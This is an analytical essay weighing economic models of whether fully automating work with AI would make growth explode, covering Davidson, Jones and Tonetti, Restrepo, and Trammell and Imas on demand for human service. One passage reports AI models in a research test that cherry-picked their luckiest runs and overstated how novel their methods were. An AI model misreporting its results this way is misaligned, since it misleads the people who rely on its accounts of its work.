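So far technology has stood still or improved at a fixed pace, but machines that meet the premise could also do the research that improves it. Growth models describe the link with an idea production function, which says how quickly technology improves for a given research effort. A standard form is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

where R is the amount of research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some experiments have to wait for others. The exponent β (beta) is above zero, because further improvements get harder to find as technology advances.

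For technology to keep improving at a steady pace, research effort has to keep growing. Over the long run, technology grows r = λ/β times as fast as research effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated r at about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. At that value, permanently having ten times as many researchers would eventually make technology only about twice as advanced as it would otherwise be.

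That is a poor return, but it can be enough. Let a be the share of output that goes to accumulable inputs. When those inputs double, output rises by a factor of 2^a, and the extra research eventually multiplies it by a further 2^r. Growth accelerates if the result is more than a doubling, which means

a + r > 1

Today a is about one-third, so the sum is about 0.65 and growth doesn't accelerate. If machines can do all the work, a is at least 0.95 even after allowing for land, and the sum is about 1.27. Each doubling of machines would then multiply output by about 2.4. Since output pays for the machines, the next doubling would come sooner.

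Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the world economy has already run on such a loop. For most of history, better technology produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This made people an accumulable input, and growth sped up over thousands of years. In the late 19th century, families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they became wealthier, so higher output no longer led to more people. Growth there then stopped accelerating and has stayed at about 2% per person a year. If higher output could buy machine researchers, the loop would start again.

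The history fits the theory well but can't confirm it alone. Estimates of output in ancient times are rough, and Davidson acknowledges other explanations for why growth increased.

When a + r is greater than 1, output in the formula reaches infinity on a particular date, an event economists call a singularity. Real output can't become infinite, so some input missing from the formula would run short first. The model implies that growth would keep speeding up until then.

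#### Automating research alone

Machines might fully take over research first, because so much of it happens on computers. If production still depended on people, the condition for growth to explode would be much stricter: r alone would have to be greater than 1. With r at about one-third, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would raise the long-run rate of technological progress only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. They conclude that machines that can produce things, including more machines, matter more for growth than machines that can do research.

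The value of r could be higher for machines, for several reasons. As research has expanded, it has taken in people less suited to it, which makes extra researchers look less useful than equally able ones would be. Another estimate that allows for this puts r at about 0.6. AI avoids the problem, since a company can run another copy of its best AI researcher. Estimates of r are also much higher in the fields that determine how many AI researchers exist. Computer chips have doubled in efficiency about every 18 months while the number of people working on them grew only a fifth as fast, which implies an r of about 5. For AI software, Trammell and Korinek derive a value above 1 from work by Daniel Eth and Davidson. These figures may be too high, since some of the progress attributed to chip and software researchers may have come from elsewhere, including from growth in computing power.

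The starting supply of virtual researchers would also be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that software as efficient as a brain could run about 10 million of them on the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026, which is about the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia chips has doubled roughly every ten months.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these figures in a model where progress in one research sector speeds up progress in others. Better software produces better AI researchers, which improve both software and chips, and the gains spread through the rest of the economy. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation fitted to recent trends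 in AI, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

The premise automates everything, so it assumes much more than they do. The six-year figure depends on recent trends continuing, and bottlenecks would leave the result unchanged only if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also draws on Halperin and Houlden's work. It gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for making more chips, the loop that relies most on factories.

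These models also don't properly distinguish the number of researchers from their ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that the usual formula implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research it gets out of a given amount of computing, and extra chips can't supply a missing capability. The premise avoids most of this problem by assuming that each machine is as able as the best people, but the problem matters a great deal for forecasts that start with weaker AI.

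Large numbers of excellent researchers might still run into limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists people, computing and data as inputs that could break the feedback loop, but adds that a richer economy could buy more computing and data. Trammell and Korinek raise the possibility that researchers have to learn from what happens in factories, hospitals and shops. In that case, even a million virtual Einsteins would eventually have to wait for the economy to generate something new to study. If progress depends on a long series of experiments that must be run one after another, extra researchers would raise the rate of progress only up to a ceiling.

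Another obstacle is that companies would have less reason to pay for inventions if new ones arrived too quickly, because an inventor profits from a new process only until somebody invents a better one. In some models this effect keeps growth steady however cheap research becomes. It would probably be weaker if governments paid for the research or one company owned a whole series of inventions.

#### What AI can do in research now

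Researchers have begun testing whether AI can improve AI without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI gave two leading models 3,000 hours of computing each on AI chips. Epoch AI asked them to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. It compared the results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

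OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, reported the luckiest results, and exaggerated how new their methods were. Newer models that already knew the human technique did better but still didn't match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them.

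This was one hard task. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar outcome on two unpublished research questions, where the scientists who had done the original research rejected both of the AI's papers. But AI agents are improving quickly on smaller tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

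Today's AI doesn't meet the premise, but these results are relevant to the order of events. If AI only slowly becomes able to do whole research projects, machines might take over much ordinary work before they take over research. In that case, the growth described in the first half of the argument would come without the acceleration described in the second.

### How confident the proponents are

Researchers are more cautious than the arithmetic alone would suggest. Davidson considers explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he gives it a 30% chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Trammell and Korinek offer no probabilities, but they find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, a result that holds across models.

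Erdil and Besiroglu themselves put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Like Shulman's forecast, that figure allows for the chance that the AI never arrives, so their odds of explosive growth given the AI are probably a good deal higher. They are not equally convinced by their three arguments:

| Source of explosive growth | How strong they consider it |
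|---|---|
| Machines can be accumulated and also improve technology, so doubling the inputs more than doubles output | Fairly strong, since standard growth models agree on it |
| The number of machine workers could grow very quickly even if technology stood still | Some evidence, but they don't strongly endorse the calculation, given its simplifications |
| Automating many tasks within a few years would cause a large one-off jump in output | The weakest of the three, and only a fallback if the others fail |

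The third argument needs only partial automation. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, machines do 90% of tasks at almost no cost, people concentrate on the rest, and output becomes 100 times larger, even though every task is essential. If that increase took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year. The result depends heavily on how easily abundant tasks can make up for scarce ones, and Erdil and Besiroglu admit that they have no good estimate of how many tasks would resist automation.

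Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu did this work, has since become more confident that growth would explode. *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that GATE, Epoch AI's larger model of AI's effect on the economy, produced explosive growth in a wider range of scenarios than its staff had expected. The staff tried adding several frictions to the model, including uncertain investors and workers who were slow to change jobs. They accept that GATE surely leaves out some bottlenecks, but they worry that adding more until growth looks normal amounts to choosing the answer in advance.

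## The case that weak links would keep growth slow

Epoch AI's staff worried about adding too many bottlenecks to their model, but many economists think bottlenecks are the main reason growth has never exploded. Charles Jones of Stanford has developed this view in the most detail. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers nearly the same question as Shulman: what happens if AI and robots can perform every task a human can? He thinks growth may well speed up, but he expects the large gains to come late, because the few tasks that machines couldn't yet do would hold back the rest.

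American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In a San Francisco Fed talk, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones pointed out that electricity, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all spread during that time without changing the growth rate for long. He thinks this is because new ideas keep getting harder to find, so the economy needs another invention on the scale of electricity every so often just to keep growing at 2%. AI might be the next such invention and keep growth at 2% for another 50 years. Jones treats this as the worst case. He admits that having spent his career studying the 2% trend biases him towards it, but he still expects AI to change things profoundly over about 25 years.

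Jones's favourite example is computers. Each of us has about 100 million times as many transistors on our desk as people had in the 1970s, and nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. Jones would call that decision a weak link, an essential task that hasn't improved and so limits total output however good the other tasks become. The idea owes a lot to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals that turned brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

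### A chain of essential tasks

The production formula in the previous section had two inputs, capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide production into many tasks instead. Each task has an output Y₁, Y₂ and so on, which we can measure relative to today's level. Total output is

Y = [a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the shares of spending that go to each task today. The number σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above 1, enough of one task can replace another altogether. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. A task's term then shrinks towards zero as its output grows towards infinity, while the other terms stay where they were. Total output remains finite, and every task is essential.

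Take an economy with two tasks that each receive half of all spending, and let σ be 0.5. The formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂)

If AI does ten times as much of the first task and the amount of the second stays the same, output rises by 82%. If AI does a thousand times as much, output rises by 99.8%, and output can never more than double however much of the first task AI does.

Spending also shifts towards the second task. In the tenfold case, the first task's share falls from 50% to 9%, because its price drops faster than its quantity rises. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. Tasks that improve slowly become a larger part of the economy, so overall growth slows towards the pace of the slowest tasks.

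When some tasks are automated, the people who do the remaining ones can benefit. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and that they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, so software that helps with it makes the others more valuable.

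### What unlimited software or unlimited thinking would add

Suppose machines could do some set of tasks infinitely well, and that those tasks now account for a share s of all costs. Their terms disappear from the formula, the remaining terms add up to 1 − s, and output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2% of American GDP, and to all work that people could do remotely on a computer. They put remote work at a third of GDP, which is half of the two-thirds that goes to labour. The last row below is an example from Jones's slides, in which 17 of the 20 links in a chain become infinitely strong. I have assumed that the 20 links cost the same.

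| What becomes unlimited | Share of costs | Output multiplies by, if σ = 0.3 | if σ = 0.5 | if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 17 of 20 equal links | 85% | 2.3 | 6.7 | 296 |

Unlimited software would make the country about 2% richer if σ is 0.5. Unlimited thinking would make it a little under a fifth richer if σ is 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti round this down to 18%). According to Conversable Economist, Jones counts cognitive work as half of all inputs in the published version of his essay and still gets a gain of 19%. The formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2, so the lower σ offsets the larger share.

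These gains are small for such a huge change, but the calculation holds the output of every other task fixed, as if nobody changed jobs. If AI did all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it would look for other jobs. They earn half of all wages, so if they were as useful in the remaining jobs as the people already there, they would double the amount of that work. With σ at 0.3, output would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%. If machinery of every kind also became unlimited, leaving manual work as the only scarce input, output would reach about 3.2 times its present level, or six times with σ at 0.5.

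That ceiling bears on Shulman's claim that the economy would expand enormously even if engineers never built robot hands as dexterous as ours. In this model the economy would triple, or perhaps grow sixfold, and then stop growing. Shulman imagines people working under an AI's constant direction, which might make each of them far more productive. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't include that effect, because in it a computer can take over a task but can't make a person better at it.

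### How low σ is

Everything in the table depends on σ, which nobody can measure directly. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their March 2026 draft and offer two kinds of evidence.

The first piece of evidence is how companies respond when wages rise relative to the cost of machinery. Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour many times and almost always find it below 1. Gechert and colleagues reviewed many of these studies and argue for an average of 0.3, while newer work by Oberfield and Raval finds 0.5 to 0.7 and Young finds 0.4 to 0.5. These estimates also include the effect of companies handing tasks over to machines when wages rise, so they should be an upper limit on σ, the elasticity between the tasks themselves.

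The second is the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. This fits Shulman's estimate that the computer industry's revenue has grown far more slowly than computing power. Both sides agree that the price of computing has fallen faster than people have found valuable new uses for it.

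The falling share suggests that σ is below 1 but doesn't show how far below. With σ at 0.3 and no new uses for computers, a hundredfold increase in computing relative to everything else would cut computing's share of income to about 1/46,000 of its earlier level. The actual share fell by less than a third over 25 years. So either computers took on new tasks almost fast enough to make up for their falling price, or σ is much closer to 1 than Jones and Tonetti think.

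I also doubt that a single σ can describe a whole economy. A shuttle can't fly without its seals, so σ is close to zero there. A family that finds restaurants too expensive can cook at home or spend the money on a holiday, so σ is higher. The estimates also come from ordinary changes in wages and prices, when one input became somewhat more abundant than another. AI might make some tasks thousands of times more abundant, and nobody has data on how people would adjust to that.

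### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to ask how much of past growth came from machines taking over human tasks. They focus on productivity growth, meaning the output growth that remains after subtracting the effects of extra capital and labour. It averaged 1.2% a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023.

In Jones and Tonetti's theory, replacing a person with a machine adds nothing at the moment it happens, because a company makes the switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps getting better while the worker would have stayed about the same. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Capital received about 35% of income, so this difference accounts for roughly all of the 1.2%.

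They then imagine that companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, when machines did about a third of all tasks, compared with about 81% in 2023. The machines would have kept improving at their old tasks, but their share of income would have fallen almost to zero, as the first task's share did in the example above. At least 87% of the productivity growth would have disappeared, or about one percentage point a year, which is half of the usual 2% growth in income per person. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, also puts automation's contribution to growth at around half.

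This accounting supports the view that the number of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do them, but it depends on very uncertain estimates of automation. No dataset records which tasks machines did in 1957, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate, decade by decade, how far machines had taken over each one. They call this measurement "heroic". If machines took over tasks at half the speed ChatGPT estimated, the difference shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and almost all the growth must have come from something else.

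The choice of σ matters less, but setting it to 0.5 implies that people's own skill and all other sources of productivity together fell by 0.9% a year for more than 70 years. That is hard to believe, so either σ is lower than 0.5 or ChatGPT's estimate is too high.

### Two speeds and three endings

Jones and Tonetti then use the model to project future growth. It includes what they call a flywheel, the same loop between output and research that the case for explosive growth relies on, but weak links slow the loop down.

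Jones and Tonetti run their model at two speeds. In the slow version, machines keep improving as they have across private business since 1950. In the fast version, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Each version has three possible endings, which differ in who does the hardest tasks. Machines might eventually do every task, or people might keep about 3% of them for ever. In the third, which is the baseline, the human share keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it.

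The growth rates below come from Jones's May slides, and the endings from the March draft.

| | Machines improve as in the past | All machines improve as in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.7% a year |
| Growth later | 2.3% by about 2050, 2.6% by 2075, 3.0% by about 2100 | 7.3% by 2030, 13% by 2040 |
| Ending if machines do every task | Growth explodes, but after 2100 | Growth explodes, with infinite income before 2060 |
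| Ending if the human share shrinks towards zero | Growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year | Growth explodes, with infinite income before 2060 |
| Ending if people keep 3% of tasks | Growth falls to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year | The same |

In the slow version, the ending makes no visible difference for 75 years. Even in the case that finally explodes, income per person is only about 13% above its old trend after half a century or so, according to the March draft. (The text dates this to 2060, but growth that reaches 2.5% only in 2075 would take until about then to add up to 13%.)

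Jones and Tonetti's projections have changed with each revision. Their January draft put income 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. In the fast version, projected growth in 2040 was 9.6% in the March draft and 13% by May. The slow version's projections for the next few decades have hardly changed.

The fast version is much less reassuring than its place in a paper about taming the explosion suggests. In the May figures, growth passes 30% a year before 2050. The dates need adjusting, because the simulation begins around 2020 with income per person already growing at more than 4% a year, which hasn't happened. It makes more sense to count from the point when machines of all kinds start to improve at the computer industry's pace. Growth would reach 13% a year about 20 years after that and pass 30% within another ten. Jones sums this up in his slides as "Growth could indeed explode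 — but slowly!"

Whether growth explodes in the baseline ending depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). It plays the same role as a + r in the previous section, and growth explodes if it is greater than 1. They show that it is roughly

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x / (1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and 3% is the growth rate of total output at the start. With σ at 0.3 and x at 1.7%, the private-business figure, Φ is about 0.98. With x at 4%, as in computing, it is about 2.1.

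The slow version is therefore almost exactly at the threshold. If x were 1.8% instead of 1.7%, Φ would be above 1 and growth would eventually explode. ChatGPT's estimates can't be that precise, so I don't think we can use the model to determine whether growth would eventually explode if automation continued as before. Its forecast of slow change in the coming decades is more reliable, because growth accelerates very gradually when Φ is anywhere near 1.

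Jones thinks the dangers of AI could arrive well before the extra growth does, so he doesn't conclude that governments can relax. A weak link delays the benefits, but someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system.

### When a bottleneck grows from 1% to 99% of spending

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin puts the Baumol argument to Shulman. Shulman replies that if some bottleneck takes 1% of spending today and ends up taking 99%, the economy must have grown at least a hundredfold on the way. The Baumol effect would then be a consequence of explosive growth, and hardly a reason to doubt it.

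In Jones and Tonetti's model, if the bottleneck's output stays the same, its share of spending rises from 1% to 99% by the time total output has grown by a factor of 99^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | How much more of everything else there must be | Growth in total output | Growth in total output if ten times as much work goes into the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.3 | 51 times | 7.2 times | 72 times |
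| 0.4 | 458 times | 21 times | 214 times |
| 0.5 | 9,801 times | 99 times | 990 times |

(The second column is measured relative to the bottleneck's own output, so it rises tenfold as well in the case described by the last column.)

Shulman's hundredfold figure is right if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.3, the economy grows only about sevenfold before the bottleneck takes up nearly all spending, at which point the economy is within 1% of its ceiling. That would still count as explosive growth if it happened in less than about seven and a half years, but further growth would depend on how fast the bottleneck improved.

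The last column shows why I think Shulman is closer to the truth than the 7.2-fold figure suggests. A task that takes 1% of spending today employs roughly 1% of workers. If machines did everything else, the other 99% would be free to move into that task, and high pay would draw them there. If work on the bottleneck task rose tenfold, total output would rise 72-fold even with σ at 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu's example in the previous section, where σ is 0.5, machines do 90% of tasks and output grows a hundredfold, relies on the same movement of workers. Without it, output would grow tenfold.

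How many people could move depends on the bottleneck. Millions could probably learn to look after small children or elderly patients. But extra workers wouldn't help much if the bottleneck were a few thousand people with a rare talent, or a legal requirement that a particular official sign something. If the bottleneck were a scarce mineral rather than labour, displaced workers couldn't relieve it, and the third column would be the better guide.

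### Whether and when the last tasks go

If machines can do every task, weak links don't prevent explosive growth in Jones and Tonetti's own model. Output then depends only on capital, and investment can increase all of it. Suppose σ were zero, so that every product needed a fixed amount of each of a hundred tasks. If machines did all hundred, doubling the number of machines at each task would still double output. When σ is low, neglecting any one task holds back output, but a society that can build more of every kind of machine can avoid this.

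Jones had reached the same conclusion earlier in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", a 2019 paper with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones that treats AI as a continuation of automation. They emphasised that bottlenecks could limit AI's effects, but noted that growth could explode if AI took over both production and research completely. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later showed how growth could stay steady through a long period of partial automation. Machines earn a larger share of income when they take on new tasks and a smaller share when they get better at old ones, and the two effects can offset each other.

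The two sides mostly agree about the premise as stated but disagree about how the world would get there. Shulman's thought experiment begins with machines that can do everything, while Jones expects decades in which machines can do only most things, and his model is the relevant one for that period. His examples of work that people may still do for several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Whether people would keep doing any of this work permanently is a separate question.

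Critics mainly dispute the assumption that the hardest tasks would be automated as slowly as in the past. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, praises Jones and Tonetti's historical accounting but points out that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised everything in their model. Coey's most important objection is that the model assumes each new idea improves machines at all tasks in the same fixed proportions. In reality, whoever automated a bottleneck that took 99% of spending would earn a fortune, so companies would aim their research there.

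This seems right, but the incentive to automate isn't new. Labour has received about two-thirds of income for as long as the data go back, so inventors have always had good reason to automate whatever people still did. Yet machines have taken over only about 2% of the remaining human tasks a year, and the rate has slowed slightly since 2000. Jones and Tonetti could fairly say that their 2% already includes the effect of incentives. But a huge supply of artificial researchers able to respond to those incentives would be new.

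Coey also suggests adding digital workers, which companies could build like machines but which would do tasks as people do. This changes the mathematics less than it might seem to, because the model already allows machines to replace people one for one at any task. A digital worker makes a difference only if it is good at the tasks that ordinary machines do badly. If it is as good as a person at all of them, the premise holds and growth explodes. If it is good at everything on a computer but useless in a kindergarten, it speeds up automation but leaves the weak links in place.

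Two of Coey's other objections could matter even before machines can do everything. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, so that ideas would get harder to find more slowly than they have so far. Machines might also help people with the bottleneck tasks without replacing them, as when an AI guides an electrician through an unfamiliar building. Either change would make growth faster than the simulations show, but nobody can say by how much until someone models it, which Coey admits is far harder than suggesting it.

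Another critic, Bayesian Investor, argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after one of Jones's talks, that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots as capable as a typical person by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Jones's assumptions imply that such robots won't arrive until the 2040s or later, and Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of the disagreement about growth to this difference in timing.

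I agree that the date when machines take over the last human task matters most, but σ would still have some influence after that. Some kinds of machine will improve more slowly than others, and if σ is low, the slow ones will limit the pace of technological progress. Growth from building more machines would continue whatever σ was. Bayesian Investor also expects weak links after 2030 and thinks they will be things like energy.

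The forecast of robots by 2030 rests on trends in AI benchmarks, especially the research group METR's measurements of the steady increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete. These are mostly computer tasks, and the author is betting that the trend will extend to physical work. Jones's slides offer self-driving cars as a counterexample. Cars drove themselves across a desert in a US government competition in 2005, but more than 20 years later most cars still have human drivers.

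Jones and Tonetti's data can't settle this, because their series for different industries end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much. If machines keep taking over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, the number left will halve in about 40 years. At the computer industry's rate of 4%, it would halve in about 17. A rate well above 4% across the whole economy, including hospitals and building sites, would be strong evidence that the past was no longer a good guide.

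## Whether anything would remain that only people can supply

Machines that met the premise would have every human skill, so no missing skill could hold back growth. But people might still insist on human service, want originals that nobody can make again, or refuse to let machines make important decisions. Capable robots might also arrive long after AI, leaving physical work to people in the meantime. Any of these could keep people in work without slowing growth, so it helps to know first when human work limits growth.

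### Work that growth has to wait for

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing indefinitely unless somebody does ever more of that work or its price rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, science, logistics and defence. Supplementary work, which Restrepo called "accessory" in an earlier draft, can stay at a fixed amount and a moderate price while the economy keeps growing. Crafts, literature, hospitality and academic economics may be supplementary.

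In Restrepo's model, enough computing can do any job, and total computing grows without limit. ("Computing" here includes the energy and equipment that physical work needs.) Machines then end up doing all the bottleneck work. If people alone did one bottleneck job, computing would pile up everywhere else and add less and less, until it paid to move some of it to that job. From then on, a worker adds only as much as the computing that could replace them. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck,

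Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's total computing, H is the computing it would take to do everybody's work, and A is output per unit of computing. H stays about the same while Q grows, so output ends up growing at the same rate as computing. Once Q is 99 times H, people contribute 1% of output. If people keep some supplementary work, it adds a limited amount and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

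When computing does the research as well, output grows faster than computing. If the return to research is 0.32, as estimated for the American economy, output grows about 1.32 times as fast, so computing would have to grow by about 22% a year for economic growth to be explosive. Computing has recently grown much faster than that.

Restrepo concludes that AI needn't cause a growth explosion, but the model takes the growth of computing as given and so leaves out the loop in which output pays for more computers. The model implies that people wouldn't hold the economy back, but it doesn't predict how fast the number of computers would grow.

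It also implies that total wages couldn't fall below their earlier level, because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. That argument fails if machines outbid people for land and energy. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* relies on limited land and energy, and its guess is a one-in-three chance of such a wage collapse within 20 years.

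Restrepo accepts that a human therapist may have a warmth that no machine can copy, but he assumes that enough computing could make up for it, for instance by providing the equivalent of a tireless team of the world's best therapists who know the patient perfectly. If many customers would still insist on a human however good the machine became, human service could be a bottleneck.

### A taste for human service

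The economist Adam Ozimek points out in EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* that machines have been able to play the piano for a century and pianists still have work. Anyone can hear the greatest concerts ever recorded for almost nothing, yet bars in nearly every American town pay live bands, including bad ones.

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, makes the fullest case that demand for services provided by people would grow. He expects spending to move to a "relational sector", where the person providing the service is part of what the customer buys. The sector includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality, which he says already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Starbucks automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas.

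Imas and Graelin Mandel also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when there were many, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. This is some of the cleanest evidence of a taste for human work, because buyers cared who made the print as well as what it looked like. But a premium of that size wouldn't hold back an economy. To be a bottleneck, human work would have to gain value almost without limit as everything else became abundant.

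Shulman's reply starts with nannies. He recalls someone, perhaps Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, saying there would never be robot nannies. A robot as good as the premise allows would be available day and night, have learned from millions of other children, never lose its temper and give expert medical care in an emergency. Parents could adjust how strongly the child bonded with it.

Shulman also asks who would provide the human services. If incomes are roughly equal, anyone who buys an hour of human service has to work about an hour to pay for it. Few parents would look after somebody else's children all day and night so that a person could look after theirs, when a machine would do it better and cost almost nothing. He imagines Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk taking turns as waiters at each other's dinners, and notes that no billionaires spend their fortunes this way.

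This argument is much weaker if incomes are very unequal. A few people might own most of the machines, and many others might be glad to work as their waiters. But each owner can use only so much service, and the waiters would compete for the work, so their wages would probably be a small part of total spending. That would make their work supplementary in Restrepo's sense, even if it employed millions.

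### What people buy as they get richer

Data on spending seem to favour Imas. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020) used household surveys from the United States and India, along with data from 39 countries, to explain why economies move from farming to manufacturing and then to services. According to Imas, they attribute over three-quarters of the change to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on things that take a lot of labour to produce. Imas adds that the top fifth of American households by income spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, with larger gaps for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

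But these figures don't separate hiring people out of preference from hiring them out of necessity. Rich families hire tutors and surgeons mainly because no machine can yet teach or operate as well, and that reason would disappear if AI matched the most productive people. Live performance is a better test of the preference for people, and it is a tiny industry. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in the sector come to less than 0.6%.

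Those last figures come from Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), in which the economist Philip Trammell begins by showing that even a mild taste for human work could eventually take over spending. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human service. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one, so nobody needs human service to live well. But suppose everyone gets one unit of it while machine-made goods multiply:

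| Machine-made goods per person | Human service's share of spending | Measured growth in consumption since the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | – |
| 2 | 12% | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 52% | 3.7 times |
| 10 | 99% | 4.2 times |
| 100 | almost 100% | 4.2 times |

People have so many machine-made goods that they value a concert ticket more than another doubling of those goods, and the price of the goods collapses. In this example, human services limit measured consumption to about four times its starting level.

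Trammell doubts that spending would move this way, because people keep inventing things to want. Economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend almost everything on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive a tiny share of spending, because people also want new goods such as cars and telephones, which no number of horses could replace. The original Coca-Cola has fallen from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth because inventors kept offering other drinks, even though one company controls its supply and many people are attached to it. A huge number of artificial researchers would also be inventing new goods.

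Human service also takes the customer's time. Trammell would pay not to watch most films, and he thinks rich people who prefer driverless taxis wouldn't take a human-driven one even if it were free. As machine-made experiences improve, spending an evening with a mediocre human performer means giving up something better.

Spending on some machine-made goods, such as weapons, might never fall away, because each side wants more than its rival. The rich could also compete for status without human servants, by trying to own the most impressive company. Hubmer's research gives some support to the view that technology can outweigh a preference for labour-intensive goods. Richer households prefer such goods, but labour's share of American income has still fallen in recent decades, as companies found more uses for equipment.

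Imas replies that Trammell's examples are too narrow, since care and education are much larger than music. He thinks factories displaced craftsmen while most buyers were still poor, and that richer buyers will return to human work. He points to billionaires who already buy handmade clothes and art. Trammell answered beneath Imas's essay that today's billionaires can't show what a future middle class would buy, any more than a rich man in medieval England could have shown how ordinary Americans spend money now. Trammell seems right about the distant future. But Imas claims only that human service would remain a substantial part of the economy, which could be true even if it didn't hold back growth much.

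### Originals and human decisions

Robots could dig up more ancient statues, but there is only one original Mona Lisa. Shulman says such objects would stop growth only if people refused to trade an hour with the painting for a planet-sized palace with its own film and drug industries. Trammell estimates that the painting is worth about $900 million, less than the film of *The Da Vinci Code* earned in cinemas after adjusting for inflation.

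Selling an old painting also adds almost nothing to GDP, which counts new production. Museum tickets and other payments for access would matter more, as would payments for natural beaches or cleared flight paths for private jets. These would employ few people because they require little labour, but they could still take a growing share of spending and slow measured growth, as human service could. They are far from doing so now.

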